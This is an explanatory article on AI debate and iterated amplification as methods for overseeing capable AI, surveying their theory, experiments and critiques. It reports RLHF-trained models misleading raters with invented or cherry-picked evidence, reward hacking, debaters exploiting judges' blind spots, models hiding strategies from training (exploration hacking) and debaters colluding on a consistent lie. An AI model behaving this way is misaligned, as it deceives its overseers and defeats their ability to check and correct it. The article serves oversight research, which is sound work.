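# AI debate and iterated amplification, and whether adversarial argument finds the truth

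## How debate and amplification are meant to work, and the objection to them

AI debate and iterated amplification are two proposals in scalable oversight, a field that develops methods for supervisors to correctly judge AI work that is too hard for them to check unaided. Researchers at OpenAI published both ideas in 2018. In a debate, two AI models argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the verdict decides which model earns a reward. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to copies of a model, and the model then learns from the combined answer.

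### Why the judge needs help

Chatbot developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers with high predicted ratings. When raters can't tell whether an answer is right, this process teaches the model to please them rather than to be right.

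Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far human approval can diverge from accuracy. They gave people three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a long story, or ten minutes to check a short program. RLHF raised the raters' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while the models' accuracy barely changed. In one of the story set-ups, raters accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and their faulty programs passed the simple tests that raters tended to write. The models were small and the raters were hurried, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found an effect in the same direction. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to above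 80%, and on one benchmark the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

The problem remains when an AI judge replaces the human rater. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) treat it as a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high training reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is assigned. They add that it gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model being trained, as supervisors of very capable systems will be.

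In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) arrived at their proposal by asking what happens as tasks get harder. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when a machine does them well. On still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could learn to point out flaws, but its criticisms may be flawed too, and somebody would then have to point that out. Debate is the limit of this process, in which two models keep criticising each other until the remaining disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle.

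### The game

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. Whatever one debater gains, the other loses, which makes this a zero-sum game.

The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, for example to favour the debater who said "the most useful true thing". One model can play both sides, much as Go programs improve by playing themselves. Human verdicts are expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict them. After training, the user can skip the debate and take the model's opening answer, on the theory that a model trained in debates will open with something it can defend.

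"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, and he would win if the debate ended there, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice takes the lead by replying that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can't add anything that might change the judge's mind, and resigns.

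The debate does not stop when the judge feels ready, because the judge in this story might have felt sure after Bob's first move and sure of the opposite after Alice's second. The exchange also leaves out nearly everything relevant, including the beaches, the mild Alaskan summer, and the fact that it is February. All the possible arguments and replies form an enormous tree, and a debate follows a single branch. If Alice had answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, she should have lost, because abandoning Alaska concedes that Bob's reply was good enough. One branch can stand in for the tree only because strong players choose it. Alice would have used a better reply if she had one. Spectators of Go make the same inference. They cannot evaluate a single move by two professionals, but they can count the score at the end and conclude that the winner is probably stronger. Irving and colleagues support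 this intuition with a complexity theory result about perfect players.

### Lying and refuting

The scheme rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues tried it with human players. Two debaters looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see, and each could reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, has to explain the green, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the spot. Each false claim forces Bob to make another until the two disagree about a single pixel, which Alice then reveals. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult in this game, though they ran no formal test and the picture always contained a decisive fact to reveal.

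If the claim holds, honesty should be the best strategy for both players at equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the original game, both debaters choose their answers, so neither has to defend a falsehood. This differs from a courtroom, and from most of the later experiments, in which researchers assign one debater the wrong answer. Some versions use a critic, a debater that only attacks an answer another debater has proposed.

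The forum post *The limits of AI safety via debate* records a useful argument over the claim about lying. The post's author expected that if accepted physics were badly wrong and both debaters knew it, the one defending the textbook would sound more plausible than the one who had to teach a new theory. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, answered that the challenger need only point out inconsistencies in the old theory at first and can present the replacement later. The author mostly came to agree with Shah, and both agreed that whether debate works depends on whether the claim about lying is true.

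### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a cooperative counterpart to debate. A person who cannot answer a question such as what the largest risks in a hundred-page design are may still be able to decompose it into smaller questions whose answers settle it. Copies of the model answer the smaller questions, the person combines the answers, and the model learns to produce the combined answer directly, so that the next round starts with better helpers. Unlike players in a debate, the copies answer subquestions independently and have no position to defend. However, somebody has to think of the right subquestions. An opponent in a debate has an incentive to look for the weak point, which Irving and colleagues count as an advantage for debate when there are too many possible subquestions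 to go through.

### The objection

A debater is rewarded for winning the verdict, whether or not it is right. In the forum post *Arguing for the truth*, a lawyer writes that litigation assumes a clash of advocates brings out the truth, and that it is an open question whether training a model to persuade does the same. At the AI researcher Samuel Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), an audience member raised the related worry that people who want the truth do not usually ask someone to defend a view he rejects. They use something like peer review, in which the author believes the claim and the reviewer looks for faults. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) add, in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, that debaters with fixed positions cannot concede even when the other side has the better argument.

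Bowman replied that peer review works because we can usually trust that people believe what they argue for. We can't assume this of AI models, so a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are suspect, is a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues partly agree, accepting that a fundamentally dishonest model would also endanger their own cooperative method. Irving and colleagues anticipated the objection. They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but nobody can define honesty in advance, and both models could earn the reward by agreeing on a consistent lie. They also noted that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach deception, which is true but shows only that debate shares this problem with the methods it is supposed to improve on.

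In this general form the objection is hard to test. It becomes testable when split into four assumptions that debate needs.

Debate works only if, between equally able debaters, the one defending the true answer tends to win. Public life gives many reasons to doubt this. The forum post *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* gives the example of an economic fallacy that is quick to state but might take a short textbook to refute. Its author still thinks debate could do better than public discourse, because each debater keeps choosing the argument most likely to persuade the judge. The debaters must be equally able because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent cannot answer. Debate could also fail if neither debater can find the flaw in a false argument.

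A true argument doesn't help if the judge cannot recognise that it is true. Irving and colleagues were hopeful that people can check a step of reasoning without understanding all its terms. For example, a reader who knows no category theory can be told that left adjoints are unique, that forgetful functors are unique, and that a certain functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and still see that this functor must be unique. They admitted that this might not hold for real judges, who tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Another of Bowman's listeners suggested that the best strategy might be to hide errors in the judge's blind spots. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of exploitation judge hacking. Bowman expected a careful judge to stop falling for a fallacy after being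 fooled by it a few times, and said that if some flaws resist such training, "then none of this works". *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can steer what the judge concludes about other things by choosing which true facts to show and how to frame them.

Training also has to find the best strategies, not merely better ones. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that could prevent this. Both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies to catch, lose the skill of catching them. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces it. For instance, a model might never use a good counterargument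 that it would prefer people not to know. They do not yet know how to rule this out. Proofs about perfect players do not cover these training problems, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues for similar reasons that learning should be at the centre of research on scalable oversight.

Finally, debate needs a question with two opposing sides, one of which is right. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, object that debate assumes one debater is truthful, when oversight matters most if we can trust no model at all. Irving and colleagues expected the contest itself to produce honesty, so the objection is strongest where training has gone wrong. It is harder to answer when both debaters are sincerely mistaken. When Bowman was asked about that case at his talk, he said the judge would have to verify the evidence and the logic,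 so a winning argument would be close to a proof and hard to check. Other questions have no right side. Alaska and Bali may not be comparable, for example, and Irving and colleagues would let a debater win by saying so if it can defend the claim. If the judge accepts such claims too easily, every debate will end with a debater pleading ignorance.

### What the experiments compare

Most experiments measure how often judges pick the right answer, which means little without a baseline. One baseline is direct answering, in which the judge gets no help from debaters. Another is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can question it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with a consultant who argues for the wrong answer exactly half the time. A win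 over consultancy therefore shows that an opponent helps when the expert is unreliable, but not that debate is better than direct answering. For this reason, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call consultancy a weak baseline and would put more weight on a clear win over direct answering. They also ran open consultancy, in which the consultant picks its own answer, to see whether the judge just passes on the model's mistakes.

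Researchers also need a judge who is at a disadvantage to the debaters, which they arrange in two ways. One is hidden information, where the debaters see evidence that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues, for example, had debaters read a science-fiction story and quote short passages to a judge who had not read it. The other is a capability gap, where the judge sees the same material but is less able to reason about it. Carro and colleagues had one strong model argue both sides before lay people and weaker models.

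Hiding information from the judge makes experiments easier to control, but it also makes debate look more effective than it is. A judge who has not read the story starts out guessing almost at random, and a single genuine quotation may supply the missing information, but no quotation can make up for an inability to follow the argument. Jiang and colleagues call hidden information a poor proxy for a capability gap. Kenton and colleagues made a similar criticism in 2024, since future systems will probably surpass people in reasoning as well as in knowledge. Kenton and colleagues' own debaters were models prompted to argue, not trained on the judge's verdicts, although in theory debate guarantees accurate supervision only after such training has converged.

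## Iterated amplification and the experiments on splitting up questions

Amplification doesn't need AIs to argue against each other, but it could fail if some hard questions can't be split into easier ones, or if mistakes in answering the easier questions make the final answer wrong.

### The training loop

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines the amplification operator, Amp(M), as the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model M. Training makes M imitate Amp(M). As M improves, the person gets better help, so Amp(M) improves too and gives M something better to imitate.

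In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, four processes run at the same time.

1. The person receives a question and asks the current model a fixed number of subquestions, one after another, then gives a final answer. The system records every step.
2. A second model learns from these records to imitate the person, both in choosing subquestions and in combining the answers.
3. This imitator takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the main model's help.
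4. The main model learns to give the imitator's final answers directly, without asking any subquestions.

The imitator saves human time. The fourth process, distillation, trains one model to give directly the answers that a slower process of many steps produced. Without it, every round would multiply the number of copies, and there would soon be too many to run. The distilled model doesn't have to keep the person's method, and may learn shortcuts that treat the question as a whole.

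Suppose a table maps each number to another, such as 1 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 2, and 2 to 8. The question is which number you reach from 1 after four steps. The person can look up single entries, and the model at first guesses at random.

In the first cycle, the person answers two-step questions alone. Starting from 1, the person looks up the entry for 1 and finds 3, then looks up the entry for 3 and finds 6, so the answer is 6. The model trains on many such answers, for many different tables, until it can make two-step jumps by itself. In the second cycle, the person gets the four-step question and asks the model where two steps from 1 lead. The model answers 6. The person then asks where two steps from 6 lead, and the model answers 8, which is the final answer. The model trains on four-step answers until it can give them directly. Each further cycle doubles the distance, but the person still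 only joins two jumps and perhaps adds one lookup.

AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, learned in a similar way. It searched through possible moves to find better ones than its neural network could find alone, and the network learned to imitate the search. But the rules of Go determine who has won. Amplification has no such outside score, so an answer counts as good if it results from the person's way of splitting up questions and combining the answers.

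That matters most for questions that involve values. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. The person might ask which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance, disruption during the works and so on. Somebody still has to decide how much disruption a faster route is worth. The hope is that the model learns such judgments from the person while it learns to answer the factual parts.

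### A tree of people, and a version with rewards

With perfect imitation and unlimited training, M and Amp(M) would eventually give the same answers. Hubinger describes this limiting case as a massive tree of people consulting each other. The person at the top asks the people below, who ask the people below them, and so on. Christiano calls it HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

The safety argument relies on the tree containing only people. Since we can choose and instruct them, we might expect to trust what they produce together. Critics reply that a person deep in the tree sees only a fragment of the problem and could carry out part of a harmful plan without recognising it. Christiano agrees that well-meaning parts don't guarantee a well-meaning whole, but he hopes to combine them in ways that add ability without adding pressure towards some other goal. A real model would also copy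 the tree imperfectly, so Hubinger considers adding regular inspections, in which a person helped by an earlier version of the model looks for signs of deception in the new one.

Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to rewards. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2018 proposal by Leike and colleagues in which models trained to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, so that each generation of evaluators helps to train a more capable one. Christiano and colleagues also suspected that in many important applications a model would maximise a reward learned from the amplified person instead of copying that person's answers. Maximising a reward makes it easier for the model to surpass its teacher, but brings back the danger of reward hacking.

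### The 2018 tests

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five kinds of puzzle. One was the table problem above, with up to 64 entries and up to 63 steps. In the other four, the model had to find the value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables, add up a function's values over every input that matched a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, or find the label attached to a point's group.

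A hand-written program played the expert, so no person took part. It split each question by a fixed rule. It never saw the whole puzzle, but it could look up single facts, such as whether a link joined two points, and the answers were always correct. Training began with small puzzles and moved on to larger ones once the model predicted its training answers with at least 85% accuracy.

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of model by ordinary supervised learning, with the correct answer to every question. Amplification solved all five puzzles without those answers, though it needed modestly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning took tens of millions of examples, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the simulated expert, depending on the puzzle. Amplification needed far fewer because the rule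 for splitting a question is much simpler than the skill of answering it.

The experiments show that the loop can be stable and that a model can learn a task from its decomposition alone. But Christiano and colleagues chose puzzles that a known rule could split into subquestions, each with one right answer. They say the tests don't show whether people can split up interesting real questions. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei called it preliminary and expected later versions to include feedback from actual people.

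### One step of an argument at a time

In an experiment published in January 2020, the research non-profit Ought tested whether a group of people could tell true claims from false ones if each person saw only one step of the argument. The experiment used no machine learning.

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert had to be at least 90% confident either that the claim was true or that it was false. The expert then built a case for the claim, whether or not it was true. In the shallow version (depth 1), the expert supported the claim directly with a few quotations from the review. In the deeper version (depth 2), the expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert attacked every step, but could use only quotations.

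Each participant saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step. Ought used a weakest-link rule, so one bad step was enough to reject the whole claim.

The participants had no useful prior opinion about the claims. When they saw a claim without any argument, their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and in a forced choice they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. For each depth, Ought chose the method of pooling judgments that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true. The table shows the results with those methods.

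| Argument shown | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (depth 0) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 28 of 51 |
| Quotations only (depth 1) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 33 of 51 |
| Subclaims and quotations (depth 2) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 34 of 49 |

Arguments helped, but there is no good evidence that deeper ones helped more. The last two rows are nearly the same, and Ought says the results do not show whether the difference is significant. Ought also chose the pooling rule after seeing the data, which inflated the figures. Two other reasonable rules lowered accuracy to 59% and 55%, compared with about 51% for rejecting every claim. Participants often disagreed widely about the same step.

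Under one of the less favorable rules, the group accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases the judges had failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the review discussed the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. Both sounded right, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't explain this because no quotation from the review showed the gap.

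The group also rejected twelve true claims. In half of them, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, one review described scene after scene of a woman putting up with rudeness until she snaps. The whole paragraph made it clear that the reviewer liked the film, but no single sentence did. Errors by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the twelve rejections.

Ought expected larger trees and rebuttals in the expert's own words to do better. Some of the failures look easy to fix this way, but the paragraph of praise looks harder. The experiment also tested only half of amplification, since experts who had read the review did all the splitting and the participants only checked the pieces. Evans (2020) presented the work in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* as a way to learn whether amplification and debate are viable. The researcher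 Wei Dai later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive and, having found nothing more recent from Ought, asked whether they were the last.

### Thinking that does not split

In the forum post *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano lists obstacles that might "totally kill" iterated amplification. One is that important parts of thinking may be too big to learn safely from a person and also impossible to divide safely.

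Hubinger's example of something a tree of people might be unable to reproduce is a flash of insight. Another example is solving a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A student who gets that far has spent weeks solving easier problems and developed a feel for the subject. A hundred people who have never seen the book, with fifteen minutes each, can't develop that feel simply by pooling their time. They could ask helpers how to approach the problem, but if most of the difficulty is in choosing good subquestions, this question may be as hard as the original.

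Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting up a question doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model working together do even 10% better than one, the model can learn from their work, and the next round starts with a better model. The copies can also work one after another, so they may be able to handle tasks that are hard to divide among people working at the same time. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics, which the copies don't have.

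This is a good answer to the complaint that splitting is wasteful, but a weaker one to the textbook problem, because small gains add up only if each round brings another, and nobody knows when they would stop. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) is a recent example of both the benefit and the limit of splitting. It made the parts of a job that follow fixed rules correct by construction and left the model only the rest. Nine models, from one small enough for a laptop to a frontier system, then scored identically on the divided subtasks, but the stronger models still did better on the one task that was not divided.

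### Errors that grow

Christiano's list also includes errors that amplification makes worse and that are hard to control. Suppose a model gets 1% of small questions wrong, a larger question needs ten small answers, and any wrong one ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the larger answer is wrong nearly 10% of the time. If the model learns to copy these answers, mistakes included, its larger answers are wrong about 63% of the time in the next cycle and almost always in the one after that.

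The 2018 tests showed a mild form of this. The model was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system, in turn, was slightly less accurate on harder questions than the model was on questions one step easier, because it needed several correct answers at once. The loss of accuracy stayed small, partly because the simulated expert could check some of the answers it received. In the network puzzle, for example, it checked whether a suggested first stop was linked to the starting point, and returned a question mark if the answers were inconsistent.

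The usual remedy for unreliable parts is to repeat the work and vote. With three independent copies and the same 1% error rate, a majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the ten-part answer fails roughly 0.3% of the time instead of nearly 10%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows that this works with language models. Its system solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves discs between pegs, in more than a million steps without a mistake. At a 1% error rate, a single chain of steps would be expected to fail after about a hundred. Each agent had one tiny subtask, several agents voted on each subtask, and the system discarded answers that showed signs of trouble.

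The Towers of Hanoi result doesn't settle the matter for open questions, because the puzzle has a known procedure and a correct move at every step.

Two good plans for a transport system may have hardly a sentence in common, so majority voting is hard to apply to them. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, and voting cannot remove a mistake that most of the copies share. Errors that people like are the worst case, because if the person keeps choosing the most pleasing answer, each cycle trains the model to please a little better. Amplification was meant to avoid this problem with human approval.

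### One path through the same tree

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and the two methods work on the same tree of questions. In a 32-step version of the earlier table problem, amplification without distillation would split the journey in half and keep splitting the halves until it had looked up all 32 entries.

In a debate, Alice states where the journey ends. Bob disagrees, so Alice also has to state where it is after 16 steps. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, and Alice has to give the midpoint of that half. After five choices they disagree about a single step, and the judge looks up one entry. If Alice's final answer is false, at least one half must contain an error, so Bob can always keep picking a half with an error until he reaches a wrong step. If she has told the truth throughout, every half he picks leads to a correct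 entry and he loses.

In theory, debate and amplification can solve the same problems, those in the complexity class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long the computation takes. PSPACE can also be defined by contests between two perfect players that last a polynomial number of moves, which corresponds to debate, or by questions that call on subquestions to a polynomial depth, which corresponds to amplification.

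Debate and amplification also both assume that the large claim follows from smaller ones and that the judge can check the smallest. Making the process adversarial doesn't remove this assumption. If the judge could look at only one sentence, a debate about the Ebert review with the paragraph of praise would run into the same trouble as Ought's participants did.

In debate, an opponent chooses which path to follow through the subquestions, which can make debate much shorter than amplification. If a judge can compare any two holiday destinations, a debate over the best one takes two moves. Alice names the best destination, and Bob has to name a better one. Amplification would have to compare destinations in pairs, like a knockout tournament, and a thousand of them would need ten rounds. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could gain the same advantage by training the questioner to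 expose inconsistencies in the answers. But because a debate follows only one path, its result depends on the opponent finding the right branch, which may be impossible when neither debater can locate the flaw.

### Recursive oversight with newer models

Several recent projects use one part of amplification without the rest. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) keeps the training loop. Models attempted planning problems, and the researchers trained the next generation on the valid plans. Later generations found much longer plans than the original model could, by building on simpler ones. However, this loop depends on an outside check of which plans are valid, and amplification is meant for questions that have no such check. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) applies the recursive idea to research and explores whether language models can help develop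 scalable oversight methods.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) keep the layers of help but replace subquestions with criticism. One person reads two answers to a question, criticises them and gives an answer of their own. The next person reads two such critiques and does the same, and so on. Wen, Lou and colleagues consider this closer to debate than to decomposition, because it goes deep into one line of criticism and does not require anyone to solve every part. But unlike a debate judge, a critic may reject both sides.

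The test used 32 graduates and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. In school mathematics, people working alone got 66% right. Those who read two answers got 83%, and those who also read two critiques got 91%. Some of this gain comes from more work, since a critique of critiques takes about as much effort as five separate answers. A majority vote among five people who worked alone reached 82%. Across the five subjects, the critique of critiques beat such a vote by one to six questions out of 64, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

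People also gained when the answers came from a model. On harder mathematics questions, they scored 44% alone, and Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 63%. People who read the model's answers scored 69%, and those who also read its critiques scored 70%. With one more layer, their score fell to 66%.

Models left to criticise themselves did worse. In most cases, their critiques at any level did little to improve on their first answers. After reading two wrong answers, Qwen2.5-14B reached the right answer only 1.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma 2 9B did so 13.6% of the time. These models are small and now old, so current ones may do better. Wen, Lou and colleagues suggest training models specifically to find critical errors, since the ones they tested mostly passed on the mistakes they were given.

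## What has been proved about debate between perfect players

The theory of debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. In this theory, the judge is a fast computer program instead of a human, and the debaters always make the best move. The goal is to work out which questions such a judge would always settle correctly.

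### Which questions debate can settle

An algorithm counts as "fast" here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. If each extra symbol doubles the number of steps instead, even a short question can take too long to answer.

The class P holds the yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer by itself. NP holds the questions for which such an algorithm can check a "yes" when given the right evidence. For example, finding out whether a giant Sudoku has a solution may take impossibly long, but checking a completed grid is quick. PSPACE, which limits memory instead of time, includes questions such as whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Showing the judge a good first move doesn't prove that the first player can force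 a win, because the opponent has many replies and each reply has many answers.

Irving and colleagues matched these classes to ways of training AI. A model that imitates people's answers corresponds to P, and a model whose answers people judge directly corresponds to NP. Two debaters who take a polynomial number of turns before the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE.

The proof takes two lines because every question in PSPACE already has the form of a game between two players, Alice and Bob. The question is whether Alice has a first move such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a second move, and so on, until a quick final check comes out as "yes". The answer is "yes" exactly when Alice can win however Bob plays. If the game consists of a single statement by Alice, it covers only questions in NP.

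Debate's advantage over direct judging depends on the conjecture that PSPACE is larger than NP. The conjecture is very safe, and nearly all complexity theorists believe it, but nobody has proved it. Even whether P differs from NP was still open in late November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic version of that problem. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the algebraic version as a warm-up for the real problem.

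### A dispute halved ten times

Suppose a program goes through the numbers from 0 to 1,023 and adds one to a running total for each prime. This takes 1,024 steps, and the correct total is 172. Alice says 173 because she wrongly counts 703 as a prime. The judge can add and can check whether one number is prime, but doesn't have time to check all 1,024.

The debate runs like the 32-step one about the table, except that Alice gives a count of primes for each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to her total, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count.

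| Round | Numbers in dispute | Alice's count, lower half | Alice's count, upper half | Bob's choice and its true count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1,023 | 97 | 76 | upper, 75 |
| 2 | 512–1,023 | 39 | 37 | lower, 38 |
| 3 | 512–767 | 18 | 21 | upper, 20 |
| 4 | 640–767 | 12 | 9 | lower, 11 |
| 5 | 640–703 | 6 | 6 | upper, 5 |
| 6 | 672–703 | 3 | 3 | upper, 2 |
| 7 | 688–703 | 1 | 2 | upper, 1 |
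| 8 | 696–703 | 0 | 2 | upper, 1 |
| 9 | 700–703 | 1 | 1 | upper, 0 |
| 10 | 702–703 | 0 | 1 | upper, 0 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 703 is prime. The judge finds that it equals 19 times 37, and Bob wins.

Each doubling of the range adds only one round. Counting the primes with up to a hundred digits would take 333 rounds, and the judge would still test a single number. The method works for any program without randomness if Alice states what is in the computer's memory halfway through the run.

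### What the proof assumes

The debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice has to know how many primes have up to a hundred digits to give the true number, and computing it with the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would take far longer than the age of the universe.

The judge must get the final check right. 703 looks prime but isn't, and a judge who believes it is will give Alice the win however well Bob has played. Irving and colleagues infer that above some level of judging ability, only the models' capacity limits debate, but they don't know whether people reach that level.

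The theorem also describes play at equilibrium, and Irving and colleagues concede that no practical system will play perfectly. They call the hope that nearly perfect players will be nearly honest "far from a solid argument". In the prime game, Bob loses if he even once picks a half that contains no error, so small lapses add up over a long debate. If he chooses correctly 99% of the time, he catches Alice's lie in about 90% of ten-round debates but only about 3.5% of 333-round debates.

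Finally, no step can involve chance. If the question is how 1,024 coin tosses would typically turn out, Alice can say that every toss lands heads. Each head is plausible on its own, so Bob can't point to a false step. Irving and colleagues left this problem open and described their complexity results as analogies only.

### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) shows that, for a narrower set of problems, debate doesn't need debaters with unlimited time. In its version of debate, the honest debater needs little more time than it takes to do the task once, even if the liar has unlimited time. The number of human judgements stays fixed as the task gets longer.

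Some proofs about debate treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that gives answers without showing how it reached them. The debaters predict what a person would say about each step. The judge asks real people, but only about the step in dispute.

The simplest protocol uses cross-examination, which lets the other players question separate copies of a debater that cannot see each other's answers. Alice writes out all her work, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads only that step and the parts it depends on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend this for tasks like drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but it is too expensive to have experts read every draft in full. Raters would read only a few sentences, however long the contract was.

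The protocol covers any task that a polynomial-time procedure could carry out by consulting people. It also covers problems where Alice proposes a solution and argues for it, as long as people could check the whole argument given enough time. These two classes correspond roughly to P and NP, respectively, with human judgement added. Doubly-efficient debate therefore covers much less than the 2018 theorem. It saves people a great deal of reading, but doesn't let them judge anything they couldn't have judged with enough time.

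Brown-Cohen and colleagues also found a way to handle random events. Alice states the probability of an outcome, and each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The fractional part of their sum determines whether the outcome occurs. Neither debater can control the result as long as the other picks at random.

For example, Alice might be reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out and estimates a three-in-four chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins if about three-quarters of them see the flaw.

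When the task involves chance, the honest debater is guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning, though repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that chance. The task must also not be too sensitive to small changes in the raters' opinions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity by a number K. If the raters' probabilities shift by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K points. The number of ratings needed grows with the square of K, so debate no longer reduces that number when K approaches the square root of the number of steps.

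The number of ratings is fixed but can still be large. When K is 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The proof only had to show that the number stops growing with the length of the task, and a less cautious version would probably need far fewer.

Three limitations remain. People must be able, in principle, to check the full working, and the debaters must predict human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also left open what happens if people answer some of the questions wrongly.

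When there is no step-by-step working that people could check, a liar may quickly produce an argument that an honest opponent would need exponential time to refute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and its successor, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), offer protocols that address this problem for questions with sufficiently stable decompositions.

### Whether the judge needs two debaters

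Complexity theorists knew by 1992 that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true statement in PSPACE, and can convince it of a false one only with small probability. There is still a good mathematical reason for making two models compete. The single-prover method turns the question into algebra, which nobody can do to a person's judgement. When the computation consults a black box, such as a person's judgement, the single-prover theorem fails but the debate theorem still holds.

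However, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) found in *How to Avoid Debate* that one prover is enough if the task is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share of the human judgements are wrong. The judge can then check just a sample of the judgements. If the task tolerates errors in 1% of them, one of their protocols, which assumes that the prover's computing power is limited, needs on the order of a hundred checks.

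Chen and colleagues argue that important tasks should be robust anyway, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on one opinion doesn't mean much. That seems right for a review of many studies, but less so for a contract in which one comma can change the meaning. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no single-prover method works for every task. When one mistake can decide the outcome, a random sample will probably miss it, and the judge needs a second debater to look for it.

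### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues worked out how much of a debate the judge must read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict.

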